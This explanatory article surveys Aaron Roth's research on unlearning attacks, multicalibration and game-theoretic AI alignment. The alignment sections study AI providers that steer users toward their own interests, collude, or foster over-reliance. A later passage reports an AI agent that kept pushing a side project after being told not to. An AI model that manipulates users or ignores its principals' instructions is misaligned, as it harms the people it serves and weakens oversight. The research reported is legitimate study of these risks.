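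Each prediction uses up some of the privacy budget, and when the budget runs out the company must retrain everything. With a total budget of ε = 0.5, a failure probability of one in a million, and ε = 0.01 per prediction, it would have to retrain after 22 predictions. Gupta and colleagues concede that the constants in their theorem rarely give useful guarantees in realistic settings.

In experiments on three image datasets, they guessed which part each record was in from each model's confidence about it, then deleted records from half the parts. The resulting models differed measurably from retrained ones. Modest noise during training, far less than the theorem requires, stopped this attack with little loss of accuracy, though a cleverer attack might still have worked. They also warned that companies could advertise deletion guarantees whose parameters make them nearly meaningless, and recommended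 that companies publish the parameters. The basic method in *Descent-to-Delete* does not have the weakness the attack exploited, because it draws its noise after each request arrives.

### Deletion can expose the deleted record

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024), by Bertran, Tang and colleagues including Kearns and Roth, showed that someone who sees a model both before and after a deletion can sometimes recover the deleted record almost exactly, even if the company unlearns it perfectly by retraining from scratch. The two versions differ only because of one person's data, so comparing them can reveal a great deal about that person.

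The finding was surprising because it applies to very simple models, and researchers had mostly worried about large neural networks, which can memorize their training data. On a linear model of income data, a leading attack designed only to detect whether someone's record was in the training set did little better than guessing. After a deletion, the attack by Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records from linear regression nearly perfectly, and it also worked well on other simple models trained on tables and images. People who ask for deletion may therefore be more exposed than if they had done nothing.

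The attacker needs a sample of data from the same population and the model's internal parameters, not just its predictions. The experiments removed one record at a time, which is probably the easiest case. Differential privacy protects against such attacks because it limits how much one record can change what the company publishes. Neel and colleagues had noted in 2020 that ordinary deletion guarantees do not cover what an observer can learn from two versions of a model. The noise in their method makes the pair of versions differentially private.

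### Forecasts that are right for every group

A forecaster is calibrated if the forecasts match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the people who receive a 70% forecast have the outcome. A calibrated forecaster can still make large errors for particular groups. If 80% of one half of the people who receive a 70% forecast have the outcome and 60% of the other half do, the forecast is right on average but too low for the first half and too high for the second. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within each of many overlapping groups.

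The size of a violation depends on both the gap and the number of people affected. For a group g, a forecast v and an outcome Y that is 0 or 1, the multicalibration error is

max over g of Σ_v | E[ 1(person is in g and receives forecast v) · (v − Y) ] |.

If everyone in the example receives the 70% forecast, each half has a weighted error of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while the error for the whole population is zero. As with subgroup fairness, errors in small groups have little weight because each group's error is multiplied by its share of the population.

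Unlike subgroup fairness, multicalibration does not have to reduce accuracy. Changing the forecast to 80% for the first half and 60% for the second lowers the average squared error by 0.1², or 0.01. In general, correcting a gap of size Δ for a share w of the population lowers this error by w·Δ². An algorithm can look for a group with a wrong forecast, correct it and repeat. Because squared error cannot fall below zero, the algorithm can make only a limited number of sizable corrections.

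This resembles boosting, a standard machine learning technique that combines many weak predictors, each reducing the errors left by the previous ones. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023), which Roth wrote with Ira Globus-Harris and others, made the link precise with an algorithm that performs both boosting and multicalibration. The algorithm needs only an ordinary regression method to find each correction, so existing software can do most of the computation.

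Roth and his coauthors also extended the idea to prediction intervals, which give a range for an unknown number. If a minority is a fifth of the population, a method's 90% intervals can contain the true value for 95% of the majority but only 70% of the minority, and still be right 90% of the time overall. *Online Multivalid Learning* (2022), by Varun Gupta, Christopher Jung, Georgy Noarov, Mallesh Pai and Roth, gave methods that achieve the promised rate in every group. They work online, meaning that the forecaster must commit to each forecast before seeing the outcome. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence, so it does not require the future to resemble the past.

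Both subjects require a list of groups in advance. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022), Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth let outsiders find the groups. A participant submits a group on which the current model does badly, together with a model that does better on it. If held-out data confirm the improvement, the algorithm builds it into the current model without worsening the results for groups that earlier submissions helped. Participants can adapt to which submissions succeed, so the organizer again has to guard against overfitting to the held-out data. In one competition that Amazon Science describes, different teams concentrated on different demographic features, which suggests that a crowd can find more of these groups than a single team would. But nobody can submit a group that the data don't record, so bounties don't solve the problem Kearns and Roth encountered with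 speech.

### How much data multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, including Roth, 2026) establishes, up to logarithmic factors, how many records an algorithm needs to bring the multicalibration error below a target τ. This number had been unknown for almost a decade. It grows as 1/τ³, compared with 1/τ² for ordinary calibration, so halving the error takes about eight times as many records instead of four.

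Ordinary calibration needs little data because a forecaster can give everyone the population average, which is calibrated but not informative about any individual case. The proof uses a set of groups that rules this out. In its hard example, the true probability rises along a line in about 1/τ small steps, and the groups force the forecaster to learn nearly all of these steps. Estimating one step to within τ takes about 1/τ² records, so estimating all of them takes about 1/τ³.

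Measured in the same way, the upper limit on the number of records needed fell from about 1/τ⁷ for the original 2018 algorithm to 1/τ⁴ for the 2022 online method and 1/τ³ for a method that Noarov, Roth and two colleagues published in 2025. For an error of τ = 0.1, that is 10 million, 10,000 and 1,000 records, ignoring constants and logarithms. The boosting algorithm has a much weaker guarantee, 1/τ¹⁰, although its designers analyzed it with a different measure of error. The 2025 method achieves the best rate with randomized forecasts, so the same person could receive different forecasts on different runs, which would be hard to defend in a loan decision. Noarov and Roth have since studied forecasters without this randomness in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, which is due to appear at a conference in 2027.

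Collina, Lu, Noarov and Roth proved a matching limit for the online setting in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026). After T forecasts, the best achievable average error shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/3), the same rate as with a fixed dataset. An adversary therefore makes multicalibration essentially no harder, although it does make ordinary calibration harder. More complicated forecasts need more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) shows that, for statistics defined in layers, its two-layer examples need about 1/τ⁴ records and its three-layer example about 1/τ⁵.

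These worst-case results assume that the number of groups grows, if only slowly, as the target error shrinks. If the number of groups is fixed at k, the forecaster can sort people by which groups they belong to and forecast the average outcome in each category. The number of records needed then grows only as 1/τ², but there can be 2^k categories, or 1,024 for ten groups. Collina and colleagues leave open exactly how the number of records needed shifts from one rate to the other when the number of groups grows very slowly.

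## Research on AI alignment, 2025 and 2026

Roth's work on alignment began with cooperation between a person and a model that have different information. For example, a doctor has examined the patient and a model was trained on thousands of records, but neither can pass all of this information on to the other. *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Roth, was presented at the theory conference STOC in 2025 and describes a method in which the two sides exchange only predictions. The model gives a probability that a treatment will work, the doctor gives another, and both revise until their estimates are close.

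Earlier researchers had proved that such exchanges quickly end in agreement, but they assumed perfect Bayesian reasoning, in which each side updates a complete probability model of the world after every message. People cannot do this, and computers usually can't either. The 2025 protocols require only that each side's predictions be calibrated, including when we look only at cases where the other side has just made a particular prediction.

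Suppose the doctor predicts that a treatment will work for 50% of a group of patients, and the model then predicts 70%. If the model is calibrated on that group, the treatment works for 70% of them, so moving to 70% lowers the average squared error by 0.04. As with the corrections in multicalibration, this reduction in error limits the number of revisions, here to at most 25 of that size across all patients. The limit does not depend on how complicated either side's information is.

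Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however. Suppose a treatment works only if exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active in half of patients, independently of the other. If the doctor has data on only one gene and the model has data on only the other, both will predict a 50% chance of success. They agree immediately, although their combined data would have predicted the outcome exactly. The protocols also require both sides to report their predictions honestly, and a company with something to sell may build a model that misreports them.

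### Competition among misaligned AIs

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that every AI provider wants to steer the user. It examines whether competition can give users the benefits of a perfectly aligned AI when no provider offers one. Roth wrote the paper with four colleagues, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML.

In their model, a user chooses an action a, and the best choice depends on a fact y that the user doesn't know, such as which disease a patient has. The user's utility function u(a, y) gives each outcome a score between 0 and 1. Each provider i has its own utility function U_i(a, y) over the same outcomes, so it cares what the user does even if the user takes a rival's advice. Market alignment holds with alignment error η if there are non-negative weights w_i that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that for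 every action and every fact

| Σ_i w_i·U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ η.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with drug companies that offer diagnostic models to doctors. Suppose two such companies each want good treatment but value prescriptions of their own drug 0.4 too highly. Whichever of the two drugs the doctor prescribes, one company's utility is 0.4 too high and the other's is correct, so their average is 0.2 too high. Because this bias is the same for both drugs, the constant c removes it and η = 0. Either company alone would have η = 0.2.

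If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average is still 0.2 too high for each drug but correct for "no drug". Averaging cancels out the companies' rivalry, but not their shared interest in selling the doctor something. No constant can therefore fix all three estimates. The best choice, c = −0.1, leaves an error of 0.1 in each, so η = 0.1.

The main theorem covers a user who tries out all the models and then uses only the best one. First, each provider commits to a model, meaning a rule for what to say at each point in a conversation. The user then works out how useful each model would be on average and picks one. In every Nash equilibrium among the providers, where none gains by changing its model alone, the user's expected utility is at least

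U* − 2η,

where U* is what the user would get from a perfectly aligned AI with the same information. With two drugs and no third option, the doctor loses nothing. With the "no drug" option, the doctor could lose up to 0.2.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user gets less than U* − 2η. If any provider switched to the perfectly aligned model, the user would choose it, and the result would be the same whichever provider switched. In equilibrium no provider gains from switching, so each provider's utility under the aligned model is at most its current utility. The same is true of the weighted average of their utilities. Apart from the constant, that average is always within η of the user's utility, so the user's utility under the aligned model can exceed its current level by at most 2η. This contradicts the assumption.

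This works only if providers respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defense attorney. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, both lawyers know the truth, and the judge's utility is the sum of theirs. If each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor calls everyone guilty, while the defense attorney calls all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent. Defendants the defense attorney calls innocent are then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge is just willing to acquit them. The judge gets two thirds of the verdicts right, no better than by convicting everyone.

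Two other theorems cover users who consult every model before acting. If a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user the best action, the same limit of 2η applies. If it could only help the user estimate how good each action is, the theorem requires a user who reports beliefs honestly and chooses better actions more often, but not always the best one. This second theorem uses the agreement protocols and assumes that the two sides' information overlaps enough to rule out cases like the two genes. Its constants are too large for practical use. With two possible actions, guaranteeing estimates within 0.1 with 90% probability would take about 60 trillion rounds of conversation.

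### Evidence for market alignment

Market alignment could arise because developers aim at the user's goals but make different errors. If these errors are independent and average to zero, a simple average of enough models will be close to the user's utility. But with 100 combinations of actions and facts, Collina and colleagues' bound requires about 415 models to achieve η = 0.1 with 95% probability. Far fewer companies build leading models, and they use similar data and methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

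The researchers tested the idea on 100 simulated AI personas, which they made by rewording a single prompt. In one experiment the personas scored 1,000 moral scenarios, and in another they rated films. The researchers then looked for the non-negative weights that best reproduced the user's scores and tested them on held-out examples. Compared with the best single persona, the best combination cut squared error by about 52% for the moral scenarios and 75% for the films. Simple averaging did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single persona. This suggests that the personas shared errors, and that the optimistic assumption of independent errors fails even in this experiment. However, the theorem doesn't require equal weights, so the results for the best combinations still support it.

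The film result is stronger evidence because the target was the average rating real people gave. For the moral scenarios, the "user" was a prompt to GPT-4.1 mini, the same OpenAI model that played all the personas. Collina and colleagues got similar results with more varied personas, including a utilitarian, a legal analyst and fans of various film genres, but one model still played them all.

They also compared survey answers from real Americans with nine language models' answers to the same questions. For 50 randomly chosen people in each of four surveys, the best weighted combination of models consistently matched a person's answers better than the best single model. These experiments don't measure η, which is the largest error over all outcomes. They measure an average, so a combination that fits well can still be badly wrong about an important decision.

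A last experiment computed equilibria in three small markets with up to six providers. As the theorem guarantees, the user always did at least as well as the lower bound. In a few cases the worst equilibrium exactly matched the bound, but usually the user did better. In most cases, going from one provider to two brought a large gain.

### Where the assumptions could fail

The user has to know how useful each model is. This requirement is reasonable for a hospital that can compare a model's past diagnoses with what happened to the patients. It is much less reasonable for advice whose quality shows only years later, or for work the user cannot judge, and a misaligned AI would be most dangerous in those cases. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users draw correct conclusions from the models' output.

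Providers also have to commit in advance. A model with fixed weights is such a commitment, but a company can update its model after winning the customer. Agents that keep memories between sessions may change their behavior even without an update. Collina and colleagues suggest that theories of communication without commitment may become more relevant as this happens.

They also assume that providers reach an equilibrium, although equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. Roth's 2008 work on games avoided this assumption by requiring only low regret. The same replacement looks possible here, because the proof compares what each provider gets with what it would get from one fixed alternative, the aligned model. Apart from ties, providers with low regret over many releases would give the user the same guarantee on average.

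In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by acting alone, but the paper does not analyze collusion. When η = 0, market alignment still gives some protection against it. Any outcome that is worse for the user than the aligned one lowers the weighted average of the providers' utilities, so at least one provider loses and has a reason to refuse. Side payments can overcome that refusal if the weights are unequal. For example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, an outcome that lowers the first provider's utility by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.5 lowers the user's utility by 0.04. The second provider can then pay the first 0.2, leaving both better off than under the aligned outcome.

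A shared interest is the more serious problem, because it can arise without any agreement among providers. If every provider profits when people spend more time with its model, or rely on it more than they should, no weighting of the providers' utility functions removes that bias, and adding competitors with the same business model doesn't help.

### Users who want different things

The first paper modeled a single user, or many users with identical goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to users who disagree. Its main finding is that users can be better off when providers tailor a model to each of them than when everyone gets the same one. The paper won a best paper award at a 2026 ICLR workshop.

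For example, two users may both need to know a certain fact. One provider wants the first user to know it, but cares more about keeping it from the second. A rival provider has the opposite preferences. If each must offer one model to everyone, telling one user means telling both, so both providers prefer to say nothing. This is an equilibrium because neither gains by disclosing the fact alone. In the researchers' construction, the users can get 1% or less of the utility an aligned model would give them. With personalized models, each provider tells the user it wants to inform, so both users learn the fact.

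The general theorem requires each provider's utility to split into separate parts, one for each user, and each user's utility to be close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern that user. Under these conditions, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with an aligned AI limited to the information the providers share. A newcomer with unusual preferences cannot remove this guarantee for existing users, as can happen with a single public model. In the researchers' example of this problem, a provider stops sharing information with anyone to keep the newcomer uninformed, and the original user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3.

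Public models can still serve everyone if each provider's utility is close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities. In tests on the survey data that treated demographic groups as users, errors were about 30 to 40% larger for this stricter condition. Some groups were harder to match than others, and among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest.

The benefit comes from combining personalization with competition. A single provider that can speak to each user privately can exploit each one separately. Personalization may also weaken users' ability to evaluate models, and the results of both papers depend on that ability. Journalists and researchers can test a public model on everyone's behalf, but if each customer gets a different model, this testing reveals less about what any particular customer will see.

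### AI in Roth's own research

The acknowledgments of the competition paper mention that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped with code and with proving lemmas. In March 2026 Amazon Science published an essay by Kearns and Roth about this kind of work, *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*. In the summer of 2025 they had used AI agents to write a 50-page paper on networks of learning algorithms that each see different features of the same data. The paper took three weeks instead of the usual months. Kearns and Roth already knew roughly how the proofs should go and described them in ordinary mathematical English. The AI turned these sketches into precise definitions, theorems and proofs. It also came up with a simple lemma they had not known, which shortened one of the main arguments. They write that in later papers AI contributed ideas crucial to the results.

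They estimated that the proofs were correct about three quarters of the time. An expert who spots an error can often get the AI to fix it, but someone who misses it may build on it and reach a dead end. The agents also failed in odd ways. One kept suggesting they return to a finished side project after they had repeatedly told it not to, and agents that wrote complex code in minutes could spend hours failing to print a loop counter. The error rate applies to the tools of that period. *The Month AI Conquered Math*, published by The Algorithmic Bridge, reported that by August 2026 AI systems had disproved several long-standing conjectures, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra.

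Kearns and Roth worry about how young researchers will learn. Doctoral students develop judgment by struggling with technical details for years, but AI can now do that work for them, and using AI well takes the same judgment. They suggest having students write some papers without AI, much as children learn arithmetic without calculators, and teaching the use of AI separately.

Kearns and Roth are also concerned about peer review. They see its main purpose as directing researchers' limited attention to the most promising work, and checking for errors as secondary. AI makes it easy to produce papers that look polished, and reviewers need a lot of time to discover that a paper is wrong or dull. Kearns and Roth warn that AI could stall the research community's progress while speeding up individual researchers. As a short-term fix, they propose automated proof checking, so that reviewers can concentrate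 on whether a result matters. This would catch wrong papers but wouldn't reduce the number of correct but uninteresting ones, which is likely to grow as AI improves.

### The alignment course and Resolution

In fall 2026 Roth taught a Penn course called "The Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment". His homepage lists new manuscripts on delegating authority to misaligned agents and on alignment methods that learn from people's preferences. It also lists his other employer, Resolution, but gives no details about it. Resolution is most likely the alignment nonprofit that launched in mid-2026 as Sequent and soon changed its name, since that nonprofit's research areas include game theory and mechanism design, two of Roth's main fields.

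Resolution aims to find principled reasons to expect that an AI far more capable than people will be safe, before anyone trains one. Its founders argue that AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear, without knowing when a fix will stop working. They plan to pursue many theoretical and experimental approaches at once, most of which they think could fail, and want AI to automate much of the research. Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

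Geoffrey Irving, who leads the organization's research, came from the British government's AI institute, which helped fund both of Roth's papers on competition. In 2018, Irving and other researchers proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AIs argue and a person picks the winner. Collina and colleagues say their work extends that idea to many AIs whose goal is to influence what the user does, not just to win.

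Resolution's founders believe that superintelligence may arrive within the next few years. Roth's papers and his essay with Kearns make no such prediction. The competition paper notes that its strategic "providers" could be AI systems that train other AIs, but it does not estimate how likely or how dangerous that would be. In the essay, Kearns and Roth write that all they can confidently predict about research a year or two ahead is that it will be "different". Resolution also plans to study which equilibria AI training can reach, a question that the theorem on competition leaves open.
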